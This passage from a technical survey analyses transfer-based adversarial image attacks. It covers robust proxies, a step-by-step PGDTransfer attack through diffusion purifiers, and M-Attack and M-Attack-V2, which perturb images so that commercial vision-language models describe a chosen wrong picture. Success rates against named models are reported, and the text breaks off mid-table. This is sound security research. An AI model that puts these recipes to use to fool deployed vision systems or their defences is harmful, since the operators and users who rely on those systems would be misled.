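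| Change in success with a robust proxy (points) | Attack budget | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Chen, without resizing | 16/255 | +32.0 | – |
| Jiang and Chen, with resizing | 16/255 | +7.1 | – |
| *Defense That Attacks* | 16/255 | +6.3 | +34.9 |
| Jiang and Chen, without resizing | 4/255 | +2.4 | – |
| Jiang and Chen, with resizing | 4/255 | −15.1 | – |
| Djilani and colleagues, average over attacks | 4/255 | −35.2 | +6.4 |

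Robust proxies helped against ordinary targets at 16/255, but at 4/255 they helped very little or did harm, probably because a small perturbation often fails to fool the robust proxy itself. The best model that Djilani and colleagues tested classifies almost 60% of images correctly even under a strong white-box attack at 4/255. The linear formula does not capture this effect because it multiplies every proxy's result by the budget, so changing the budget never changes the order of the proxies.

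Both studies that tested robust targets found that robust proxies work better against them. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that those of robust targets aligned better with robust proxies than with ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. The gains at 4/255 were small, however. Against a robust Swin transformer, the largest improvement they reported was for BASES, which uses queries to weight several proxies, and its success rate rose only from 1.3% to 12.6%. Switching to robust proxies also reduced BASES's success rate against the ordinary ResNet-50 from 81.1% to 17.9%, so an attacker who doesn't know the target faces a dilemma.

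Choosing the most robust proxy available is not a reliable rule either. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and used one random model from each tenth of the ranking as a proxy. Robustness did not predict transfer, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack. However, ten proxies are too few to detect a moderate relationship, and a correlation can miss a pattern in which transfer rises and then falls as robustness increases. The ranking also included only defended models, so the result is weak evidence about how a slightly robust proxy compares with an ordinary one.

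### Classifiers that resist PGD but make poor proxies

A classifier that resists attacks only through gradient masking is unlikely to make a good proxy. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, where they trained classifiers with reinforcement learning and attacked them with ordinary gradient methods.

The method treats the classifier's output probabilities as the policy and naming a label as the action. The reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. During training, the program picks a label at random half the time instead of using the policy. This makes the training signal much noisier than in supervised learning, which gives the network the correct label for every image.

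On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the accuracy of a small supervised network to 5.0%, but left the same network trained by reinforcement learning at 55.8%. The perturbations were large, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 32 levels out of 255, so such high accuracy without adversarial training is suspicious. The advantage almost vanished under the stronger attacks in AutoAttack. One of them left the supervised network at 15.4% and the reinforcement-learning network at 16.7%. Under Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients, they scored 11.6% and 12.0% respectively.

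Zou and colleagues then tested how well the PGD examples transferred between four versions of the network:

| Accuracy left on each target (%) | Examples from supervised network | From supervised, adversarially trained | From reinforcement learning | From reinforcement learning, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.8 | 7.2 | 48.5 | 43.2 |
| Supervised, adversarially trained | 9.5 | 5.7 | 50.1 | 44.9 |
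| Reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 7.9 | 48.8 | 42.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, adversarially trained | 30.9 | 22.6 | 54.3 | 46.9 |

Adversarial examples made on the supervised networks worked on almost every target, including the network trained by reinforcement learning. Examples made on the reinforcement learning network left every target with at least 48% accuracy. They were no more effective on the network that produced them, so most of the weak transfer probably comes from PGD failing to find strong examples on that network. The stronger attacks can fool it, and their examples might transfer better, but the transfer test used only PGD.

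PGD went wrong on the network trained by reinforcement learning because successive steps partly undid each other. Each step's gradient had a cosine of about −0.2 with the previous one, compared with about 0.8 on the supervised network, where the attack made steady progress. The gradients were also smaller on the network trained by reinforcement learning.

Adversarial training, by contrast, tends to make gradients steadier. Jiang and Chen measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient after random changes of up to 1/255, and found that it averaged 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for an adversarially trained one. Accuracy under PGD is therefore a poor guide to a model's value as a proxy, because both kinds of training can raise it but only adversarial training gave the attacker a steadier gradient to follow.

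The table also gives a little support for slightly robust proxies. Adversarial training of the supervised network was too mild to protect it against PGD, but examples made with the adversarially trained version still left the most resistant target with 22.6% accuracy, compared with 30.9% for examples from the ordinary supervised network.

### "Proxy robustness" as a defender's term

*Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (Fu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses a very similar phrase, "proxy adversarial robustness", to mean the ability of an ordinary CLIP model to resist adversarial examples computed on a CLIP model with a different architecture. Their proxy helps the defender and has not been trained to resist attacks.

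Fu and colleagues tested four versions of CLIP, two with vision transformers as image encoders and two with convolutional networks. With a budget of 1/255, adversarial examples computed on the other three versions lowered the accuracy of one transformer version by no more than 20% on several datasets. The convolutional versions were less resistant. When the examples were computed on a transformer version with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, the other versions kept at least 75% of their accuracy on unperturbed images.

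This resistance depends entirely on the attacker using the wrong model. Applying AutoAttack directly to an ordinary CLIP, with a perturbation budget of 1/255, reduced its average accuracy over 16 datasets from 59.9% to 1.7%. Fu and colleagues propose a defence that perturbs images to fool one CLIP, then trains that CLIP to copy another version's answers to the perturbed images. This raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 11.4%.

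The finding means that an attacker with the public weights of one CLIP model cannot reliably fool the others with those weights alone. But these tests used a weak transfer attack, with ten steps of PGD on a single ordinary proxy and no momentum or random transformations. Springer and colleagues used a proxy that was not a CLIP model and made CLIP choose a specific wrong label on 26.7% of images, though with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

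CLIP's gradients resemble those of an ordinary classifier. Jiang and Chen measured a consistency of 0.72 for one version of CLIP, far below the 0.98 of a robust ResNet-50. If their account is right, averaging over transformations should help more with CLIP proxies than with robust classifiers.

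## A diffusion purifier as the proxy

An attacker can also build a hard-to-fool proxy without retraining, by placing a purifier in front of an ordinary classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests this with an attack called PGDTransfer, which computes its perturbation through a diffusion purifier and averages over the purifier's random noise. This makes it a direct example of proxy-robust EOT.

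### How diffusion purification works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which first mixes the incoming image x′ with random noise z:

x_noisy = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · z

The number α starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the noise increases. A diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of perturbed images steadily closer to that of clean ones. But too much noise erases what the picture shows, so the defender must choose a moderate amount.

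DiffPure usually uses 150 of 1,000 noising steps for ImageNet. With a standard noise schedule, α is then about 0.79 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 59 levels out of 255. A perturbation of at most 4 levels can still survive if it is spread evenly over an area, because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and largely cancels out. Averaged over a block of 32 by 32 pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of only 59/32, or about 1.8 levels, which is less than the 4 levels by which a perturbation can brighten the whole block. The diffusion model is also unlikely to remove such a change, because photographs contain a lot of smooth variation. Faint patterns the size of a pixel mostly disappear with the noise because they look like it.

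### PGDTransfer step by step

Backpropagating through a purifier takes memory for every denoising step. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reduced the memory needed by removing the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and computing gradients through the shorter chain. Using these gradients with EOT, they cut the GDMP purifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24.1%, compared with 75.6% under BPDA.

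Lee and Kim used the short chain to attack the purifier it imitates. PGDTransfer uses one as a proxy for other purifiers. The chain adds 150 steps' worth of noise and removes it in three steps with DDIM, a sampling method that can denoise without adding fresh randomness. Write g(x; ω) for this purifier with starting noise ω, and f for the classifier behind it. The attack looks for

the δ that maximises (1/K) · Σₖ L(f(g(x + δ; ωₖ)), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255

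It proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Pass the current image through the purifier five times, with new noise each time, and classify the results.
3. Average the five losses and backpropagate through the classifier and the denoising steps to the pixels.
4. Take a PGD step of 1/255 to raise the average loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 40 rounds, and keep the image with the highest average loss.

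The attack uses no momentum, resizing or second proxy. The researchers kept it simple so that any transfer would be easier to attribute to similarities between the defences than to a clever attack.

### Why the perturbation should carry over

A small example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose a classifier's loss has a gradient of 3 along a coarse pattern and 4 along a fine one. A mild filter lets through all of the coarse pattern and half of the fine one, while a strong purifier lets through only the coarse pattern. By the linear formula of Demontis and colleagues, one unit of straight-line budget adds the following loss on each target:

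| Perturbation computed through | Target without purifier | Target with mild filter | Target with strong purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Mild filter | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Strong purifier | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The perturbation computed through the strong purifier works equally well against all three targets because it uses its whole budget on the pattern that they all let through. The other perturbations use part of their budget on detail that the strong purifier removes.

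Coarse patterns seem to survive purification well. The latent-space attack of Shaar and colleagues, which produces mostly coarse perturbations, used a ResNet-50 proxy and succeeded on 63.9% of images after DiffPure purification, compared with 35.5% for the best of seven other attacks. Its proxy included no purifier, though its perturbation budget was about 16/255.

*Shared Vulnerabilities* provides more direct evidence through sensitivity maps. The researchers added random noise to an image several times, purified each copy, and marked where the output still varied with the noise and where the purifier had suppressed it or pushed it in a constant direction. Every pair of purifiers had maps with positive cosine similarity. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because maps can agree by chance when one mark is much more common than another. If two unrelated maps each have −1 at 80% of locations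 and +1 at the rest, their expected cosine similarity is 0.36.

### Results against eight purifiers

The experiment used 500 images from an ImageNet-like collection and put the same undefended ResNet-50 behind every purifier. Three of the purifiers are simple: a filter that averages neighbouring pixels, added noise followed by a Gaussian blur, and heavy JPEG compression. The other five use diffusion models. The table gives the success rates of untargeted attacks at 4/255, with the type of proxy in brackets.

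| Attack success rate (%) | Plain PGD (no purifier) | PGDTransfer (mean filter) | Diff-PGD (diffusion, one sample) | DiffAttack (diffusion) | PGDTransfer (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 100.0 | 51.4 | 69.0 | 81.6 | 87.6 |
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 100.0 | 86.6 | 92.4 | 94.2 |
| Noise and blur | 32.8 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 94.2 | 96.2 |
| JPEG | 19.4 | 35.8 | 67.4 | 78.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 7.4 | 49.0 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
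| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 44.4 | 64.2 | 77.0 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 8.8 | 44.2 | 54.6 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 6.0 | 9.8 | 50.6 | 65.6 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 13.2 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Average of the eight purifiers | 16.5 | 39.9 | 65.6 | 76.2 | 79.5 |

The paper's headline figure of 80.4% also counts the classifier without a purifier. Leaving it out makes little difference for PGDTransfer.

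Most of the results fit the example. A perturbation computed through the mean filter always defeats that filter but rarely defeats DiffPure, while one computed through the diffusion purifier works on every target. But the example wrongly predicts that the milder proxy should do better on the undefended classifier. The diffusion proxy did better there by 36 points, so it must also reduce overfitting in some way that a simple account of filtering doesn't explain.

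With DiffPure, computing proper gradients through the denoising chain improved the attack more than averaging over EOT samples did. BPDA, which runs the purifier but ignores it when computing the gradient, succeeded on 15.8% of images with five EOT samples. Proper gradients raised this to 49.0% with a single sample and 63.6% with five.

*DiffAttack* (2023), PGDTransfer's closest competitor, adds losses at intermediate denoising steps. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argued that such additions disrupt the optimisation, and PGDTransfer's small but consistent lead over *DiffAttack* fits that view. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argued that averaging over all noise draws makes EOT ineffective against purifiers, and that an attack should concentrate on vulnerable draws. Its method averaged 64.3% on the eight purifiers, about the same as Diff-PGD with one sample. *DiffHammer*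 was designed to attack a known purifier, and concentrating on particular draws may be a poor way to prepare for an unknown one.

The 91.2% for SSNI is surprising because plain PGD hardly affects this defence. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) introduced SSNI, which adjusts the amount of noise for each image. Perhaps a perturbation that has already survived one purifier looks natural enough to receive less noise.

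Some of the errors may be unrelated to the attack. The researchers say that every system classified their 500 images correctly beforehand, yet they report error rates of 2.2% to 13.0% for the purified systems without an attack. The mean filter had the highest rate, and it has no randomness that could explain it. At worst, this somewhat inflates the results for the simple defences, but it cannot explain the results on DiffPure, whose error rate without an attack was 4.8%.

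The success of a targeted attack is harder to attribute to general image damage, because the attacked model has to give one particular wrong answer. With a budget of 16/255, PGDTransfer produced the chosen label on 66.0% of images after DiffPure and 84.2% after JPEG compression, compared with 34.0% and 53.8% for Diff-PGD.

### How many samples and denoising steps

The researchers also varied the number of EOT samples and the length of the denoising chain:

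| Samples | Denoising steps | Minutes per image | No purifier (%) | JPEG (%) | DiffPure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 69.0 | 67.4 | 49.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.9 | 67.4 | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.0 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 63.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.3 | 87.6 | 82.2 | 63.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.4 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 64.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 21.4 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 67.4 |

Going from one sample to five adds about 15 points on both JPEG and DiffPure. Ten samples add at most another four points and take nine times as long, mostly because the hardware could not process more than five samples in parallel. In principle, an attacker could run two batches of five and add up the gradients, which should only double the time.

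Averaging helps even against targets with no randomness, such as JPEG compression or the bare classifier, so it must be reducing overfitting to particular noise draws. Random resizing usually weakened Jiang and Chen's attacks from adversarially trained proxies, but those proxies' gradients were already mostly steady, whereas a purifier's gradient varies from run to run.

As the denoising chain gets longer, attack success stops rising after two steps against DiffPure and after about three against JPEG. Against the undefended classifier, it is still rising at five steps.

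### What the attacker already knew

PGDTransfer makes no queries and never uses the target purifier, but it does use the target's classifier. The researchers put the same ResNet-50 behind every proxy and target purifier to isolate the effect of the purifiers. They point out that a shared classifier does not guarantee transfer, since the mean-filter proxy used the same classifier and still failed against DiffPure. That is true, but it doesn't show that the attack would work with a different classifier.

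An earlier experiment suggests that much of the success would disappear if the classifier changed. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) introduced Diff-PGD and tested it on purified classifiers with a budget of 16/255. It succeeded 88% of the time against the purified ResNet-50 used to compute the attack, but only 28% to 38% of the time when four other convolutional networks were placed behind the purifier. Plain PGD succeeded against those four 17% to 26% of the time, so attacking through the purifier still helped a little. Averaging over several samples might narrow the gap, but *Shared Vulnerabilities* did not test PGDTransfer on a different classifier.

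Four of the five diffusion purifiers targeted also used the same 150 noising steps as the proxy, a setting that a real attacker might have to guess. The exception, MimicDiffusion, used 1,000, and the attack still succeeded on it 80.8% of the time.

### Does one breach expose the family?

For purifiers in front of a known classifier, the results support a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", because the effect depends on which defence the attacker breaches. Breaking the mean filter exposed the noise-and-blur defence and little else, while breaking a diffusion purifier exposed all eight defences to a considerable extent. Even if a defender switched between those eight at random, the attack on the diffusion purifier would still succeed about four times in five.

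The evidence for adversarially trained classifiers is much weaker. The researchers computed plain PGD perturbations on each of four such classifiers and tested them on the other three. At 4/255, average success was 5.8%. To account for some targets being harder to attack, they also divided each success rate by that of a white-box attack on the same target. The resulting ratios were 10% to 32%, so most perturbations that work on one robust classifier fail on another. With a budget of 16/255, average success rose to 37.2%.

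They found more transfer in a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, when they swapped its image encoder between three adversarially trained versions of CLIP. At 4/255, perturbations transferred between these versions on 6.0% to 11.8% of questions, which is 43% to 91% of the white-box rate. All three versions started from the same CLIP model, which may explain part of this transfer.

The experiments tested transfer only within each kind of defence. Perturbations computed through a purifier were not tested on an adversarially trained classifier, and none of the purified targets used such a classifier after the purifier.

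An attack that completely breaks DiffPure need not break every defence built on the same diffusion model. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) describes a different type of purifier, which repeatedly adjusts the incoming image towards versions denoised at several noise levels. A second model, trained on adversarial examples, helps to identify the perturbation. Wesego and Rooshenas used an attack from *DiffBreak* to compute coarse perturbations against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, which reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 0%. On the same images, their purifier kept 94.7% accuracy and an earlier one of the same type kept 93.2%, although both used DiffPure's diffusion model. Neither paper tests PGDTransfer against these purifiers.

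### What defenders could change

*Shared Vulnerabilities* recommends training defences to have different weaknesses, for example by pushing their gradients or sensitivity maps apart, and testing them against transferred attacks as well as direct ones, but it does not test whether this works. The results of Xue and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of keeping the classifier behind the purifier private and avoiding standard public weights.

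Another option is to purify each image several times and take a majority vote. Kassis and colleagues found that this partly protected against perturbations with a fixed budget per pixel, but their coarse perturbations defeated it.

Hiding only the purifier offers less protection. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured this on 60 web-shop pages for AI agents. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attack accounted for it. PGDTransfer beat JPEG compression on 82.2% of images without including it in the proxy.

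## Averaging over crops to mislead commercial vision-language models

An attacker using PGDTransfer knows the target's classifier. Someone attacking a commercial vision-language model knows much less, because companies rarely publish these models' weights or the design of their image encoders. M-Attack (2025) and its successor M-Attack-V2 (2026) use several openly available image encoders as proxies. These encoders are ordinary rather than robust, and both attacks use random crops of the image to reduce overfitting.

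### Matching another picture's embedding

A vision-language model describes pictures in its own words, so the attacker has no list of labels to choose from. They choose a target image instead. To have a photograph of a dog described as a child eating cake, they take a picture of a child eating cake and perturb the dog photograph until the proxies give the two pictures similar embeddings. With z for the target image and f₁ to f_N for the proxies, the problem is

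maximise (1/N) · Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(x + δ), fⱼ(z) ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker hopes that the target model's encoder will also confuse the two pictures, and that the rest of the model will then describe the wrong one.

This objective transfers badly on its own. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested AttackVLM, which introduced the objective for vision-language models in 2023. It succeeded at most 2% of the time on any of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. They found that failed perturbations from AttackVLM and two later attacks were spread almost evenly over the image, without recognisable shapes. The target models often described these images vaguely, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Gemini 2.0 did so for 45% to 76% of the failures, and the other two models for 6% to 29%.

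M-Attack adds random cropping. At each step it cuts out a random region covering at least half of the perturbed image, enlarges it to full size, does the same to the target image and matches the two crops. This is EOT with one sample per step, like the input diversity of Xie and colleagues, except that it also randomizes the target.

Cropping seems to work by preventing overfitting. When Li, Zhao and colleagues matched whole images instead, the embeddings were closer together than with any other variant, but the attack transferred worst. Cropping the perturbed image was essential, while cropping the target image made little difference. Rotating or shifting the perturbed image also worked fairly well, but changing its colours did not. Using one proxy encoder instead of three reduced success by about 40%.

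M-Attack's success depended heavily on both the budget and the target:

| M-Attack's success in 2025 (%) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 4/255 | 26 | 11 | 1 |
| Budget 8/255 | 82 | 46 | 5 |
| Budget 16/255 | 95 | 78 | 29 |

### Why overlapping crops give different gradients

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that M-Attack's gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions from one step to the next. They kept the target crop fixed, took two random crops of the perturbed image and compared the gradients in the region that both crops covered. The average cosine similarity dropped below 0.1 once the shared region was less than 80% of the total area the two crops covered. When the target crop also varied, as it does in M-Attack, the similarity was close to zero.

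They attribute this mainly to how vision transformers read images. A transformer cuts its input into square patches on a fixed grid and processes each patch as a unit. If the crop moves slightly, the grid falls on different pixels, so every patch has different contents and the network distributes its attention differently. The gradients are also large at a few pixels and small elsewhere.

Suppose the model cuts a row of pixels into patches of four, and only the first pixel in each patch matters. The gradient is (4, 0, 0, 0) in every patch. If the crop moves by one pixel, the gradient at the original pixels becomes (0, 4, 0, 0). The cosine similarity between these two gradients is zero, although the crops share nearly all their pixels. ResNet-50, which slides small filters across the image instead of using large fixed patches, gave consistent gradients when crops overlapped a lot.

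An attack can succeed even when the gradients from different crops are nearly unrelated, but it will be slower. M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o because even a small component common to all the gradients builds up over hundreds of steps. Averaging the gradients from several crops before changing the image should make each step more useful.

### The average and its variance

Zhao and colleagues restate the problem as an average over two random choices:

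minimise E_{T∼D, y∼Y} [ L(f(T(x + δ)), y) ] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here T is a random crop of the perturbed image, y is a reference embedding for it to match, and the loss L falls as the two become more similar. Averaging over T comes from the original EOT objective, but averaging over y is new. Each new crop of the target image changes what the perturbation should achieve, whereas cropping the perturbed image only gives another view of the same perturbation. For example, if the crop of the child eating cake shows mostly wallpaper, that step pushes the dog photograph towards wallpaper.

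M-Attack estimates the whole average from one pair of crops per step. M-Attack-V2 normally uses ten crops of the perturbed image. Write the gradient from crop k as gₖ = μ + ξₖ, where μ is the average over all possible crops and ξₖ is the part specific to that crop. The average of K gradients is

ĝ = (1/K) · Σₖ gₖ = μ + (1/K) · Σₖ ξₖ

Averaging leaves μ intact and makes the crop-specific parts partly cancel. If σ² is the average squared length of ξₖ, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts of two gradients, Zhao and colleagues bound the variance of the average by

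Var(ĝ) ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ̄ · σ²

The first term shrinks as the number of crops grows, while the second approaches ρ̄σ². With σ² = 1 and an illustrative ρ̄ of 0.2, the bound is:

| Crops per step (K) | First term | Second term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.198 | 0.208 |

The first ten crops remove most of the variance that averaging can remove. Another ninety lower the bound by only 0.072, and no number of crops can bring it below 0.2.

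A positive ρ̄ in the second term means that the crops share some of their error, because μ already contains their shared direction. Zhao and colleagues instead interpret the term as a sign of directions that the crops usefully share. If the attack draws its crops independently and nothing else is random, the errors are uncorrelated and the variance is σ²/K. In M-Attack-V2, the references are also altered at random, and all the crops in a step have to match the same ones. A misleading reference pushes every crop's gradient the wrong way, and using more crops of the perturbed image cannot correct that.

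With M-Attack-V2, the cosine between the gradients of successive steps rose from nearly zero to about 0.2. Averaging could account for most of this. If gradients of equal length have an average cosine of r with one another, then two separate averages of K such gradients have a cosine of

K · r / (1 + (K − 1) · r)

For r = 0.025 and K = 10, this gives 0.20.

### Auxiliary targets and momentum

To make the references more reliable, M-Attack-V2 stops cropping the target image heavily. It keeps at least 90% of the picture and adds two similar pictures, the auxiliary targets, which it finds by comparing embeddings in a large photograph collection. For each crop, the loss is

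L(f(T(x + δ)), y₀) + (λ/P) · Σₚ L(f(T(x + δ)), yₚ)

where y₀ is the embedding of the slightly altered target image, y₁ to y_P are those of the auxiliary targets, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Other pictures of children eating cake vary in their details but share the main content, so they should lead the attack towards the content instead of the quirks of one photograph.

Zhao and colleagues support this with bounds on how far a reference can drift from the target's embedding. If the encoder never moves an embedding by more than c times the change in the pixels, a heavy crop that changes the pixels by α on average can shift the reference by at most cα. For an auxiliary picture whose embedding is a distance d from the target's, a slight pixel change of β limits the drift to cβ + d. For illustration, if c = 2, α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and d = 0.4, the limit is 1.0 for the crop and 0.6 for the auxiliary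 picture. But if the closest available picture is at a distance of 0.9, its limit rises to 1.1. The method therefore depends on finding close matches, and a lower limit does not prove that the actual drift is smaller.

Momentum extends the averaging across steps. M-Attack-V2 keeps a running average of past gradients:

mₜ = β₁ · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) · gₜ

If β₁ is 0.9, a common choice, and errors are independent from step to step, the running average has the same variance as an average of 19 gradients. It needs no extra gradient calculations, but the older gradients are slightly out of date because the image has changed since. The attack also divides each pixel's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, which stops a few pixels with large gradients from dominating.

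### Choosing the proxies

Zhao and colleagues considered ten encoders from three families: CLIP, BLIP-2 and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. Perturbations transferred worst between encoders with different patch sizes. The researchers therefore chose four CLIP encoders, one with patches 14 pixels wide, one with 16 and two with 32, so that a perturbation has to work on several patch sizes at once.

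Zhao and colleagues chose the proxies partly by comparing how well different sets worked against three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. M-Attack-V2 therefore needs no queries to perturb an image, but its design already reflects how some commercial models respond. The main results are for newer models, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because successive models from one company may have similar encoders.

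More varied proxies would have worked better still. Adding DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model, to the four CLIP encoders raised success from 60% to 73% on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on its GPT-6.1 Sol. These gains fit the general finding that proxies help more when they depend less on one another.

### Results on commercial models in 2026

The main experiment used 100 pairs of source and target images and a budget of 16/255. For each pair, the target model described both the perturbed image and the target image. GPT-6.1 Sol then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack counted as a success if the rating exceeded 0.3. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs on five of the six models:

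| Attack success rate (%) | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 26 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 28 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 32 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 87 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 72 | 88 |

The larger experiment gives lower success rates but confirms the improvement. It is also more reliable, because results from the small samples vary a lot. The paper's tables list success rates of 58%, 72% and 76% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna under apparently identical settings, so differences of a few points in the 100-pair tests mean little.

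A rating above 0.3 is a lenient standard, because a description can pass while missing much of the target image. Chance resemblance adds little to the success rates, since AttackVLM scored at most 3% on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Zhao and colleagues also used a stricter measure based on keywords that people had listed for each target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". M-Attack-V2 produced descriptions that matched every keyword for 20% of images on GPT-6 Astra, 16% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 10%, 6% and 30% for M-Attack.

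The perturbations are often visible at this budget. When participants sorted M-Attack-V2's images from unaltered ones, they recognised 42% of the perturbed images and wrongly flagged only about 2% of the others. Halving the budget to 8/255 reduced the share they recognised to 27%. In a separate comparison, the same reduction lowered attack success from 68% to 44% on GPT-6 Astra, but only from 100% to 98% on Grok 4.7. At 4/255, success was at most 20% on the three GPT-6 models.

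Visual reasoning gave little protection against M-Attack-V2, which succeeded on 98% of images with OpenAI's o3. The model can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. It sometimes flagged an area as suspicious but still gave an answer close to the target image.

### How much of the gain comes from averaging

M-Attack-V2 changes several things at once. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method while keeping the same four proxies:

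| Attack success rate (%) | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 58 | 68 |
| One crop per step | 44 | 57 |
| One crop per step, no auxiliary targets | 32 | 49 |
| No momentum | 46 | 70 |

Averaging over crops adds 14 points on GPT-6 Luna and 11 on GPT-6 Astra. Momentum helps on Luna but makes no clear difference on Astra. Without multiple crops or auxiliary targets, the attack still scores somewhat higher than M-Attack did in the main experiment. The new proxies and momentum may explain this gap, but it is small enough that it could be partly due to chance.

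More crops also take more computation. M-Attack-V2 does better with 100 steps than M-Attack with 500, as Zhao and colleagues point out, but it uses ten crops per step and so computes 1,000 gradients per proxy, compared with M-Attack's 500. A version with two crops per step gives a fairer comparison. It took 9% longer than M-Attack and raised success by 13 points on Claude 3.7 and 6 points on GPT-4o, so the improvement does not come only from extra computation.

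As the number of crops increased from five to forty, success rose gradually from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol. This fits the diminishing returns in the variance bound, but the results for GPT-6 Luna ranged from 58% to 80% with no clear trend.

The improvement over M-Attack also fits Jiang and Chen's account, in which averaging should help with noisy proxies such as CLIP. Zhao and colleagues did not test robust encoders, so it is unknown whether their averaging would help or harm an attack that used them.

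### Tests by other researchers

M-Attack-V2's improvement also holds in another group's tests under a stricter standard. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, ran both attacks on 1,000 pairs and counted a success only when the similarity rating was above 0.5. M-Attack-V2 raised the success rate from 23.0% to 36.9% on GPT-5.4 and from 52.7% to 70.2% on Claude 4.7.

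Their own attack, PRAF-Attack, did better, with 60.8% on GPT-5.4 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. It keeps M-Attack's random crops but also matches features from the middle layers of the proxies, instead of only the final embedding. In a test on 100 pairs, removing the procedure that selects those layers cut success on GPT-5.4 from 69% to 36%. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) similarly argues that matching only the final layer overfits the proxies.

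In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on 15 models. They called M-Attack-V2 the strongest earlier method, even though they ran it without its auxiliary targets because their test allowed only one target image per attack. Their own attack beat it by 12.3 points on Claude Opus 4.6. They argue that neighbouring patches contain much the same information, so the embedding of a crop largely repeats that of the whole image. Their attack therefore matches finer differences between patches. It also filters the finest detail out of the pixel gradient, because that detail tends to be specific to the proxy.

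The ranking of attacks also depends on the proxies. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) introduced MPCAttack, which combines encoders trained in different ways. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that MPCAttack did slightly better than M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4 and much better on Gemini 3.1 (62.5% against 43.8%). When Zhao and colleagues gave M-Attack-V2 the same proxies as MPCAttack, M-Attack-V2 scored 24 to 32 points higher on the three GPT-6 models. The two were level on Claude, Grok and Gemini, where both almost always succeeded.

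### Compression and purification

Zhao and colleagues tested two defences that process the image before the model receives it, but only with older targets:

| M-Attack-V2's success (%) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99 | 67 | 97 |
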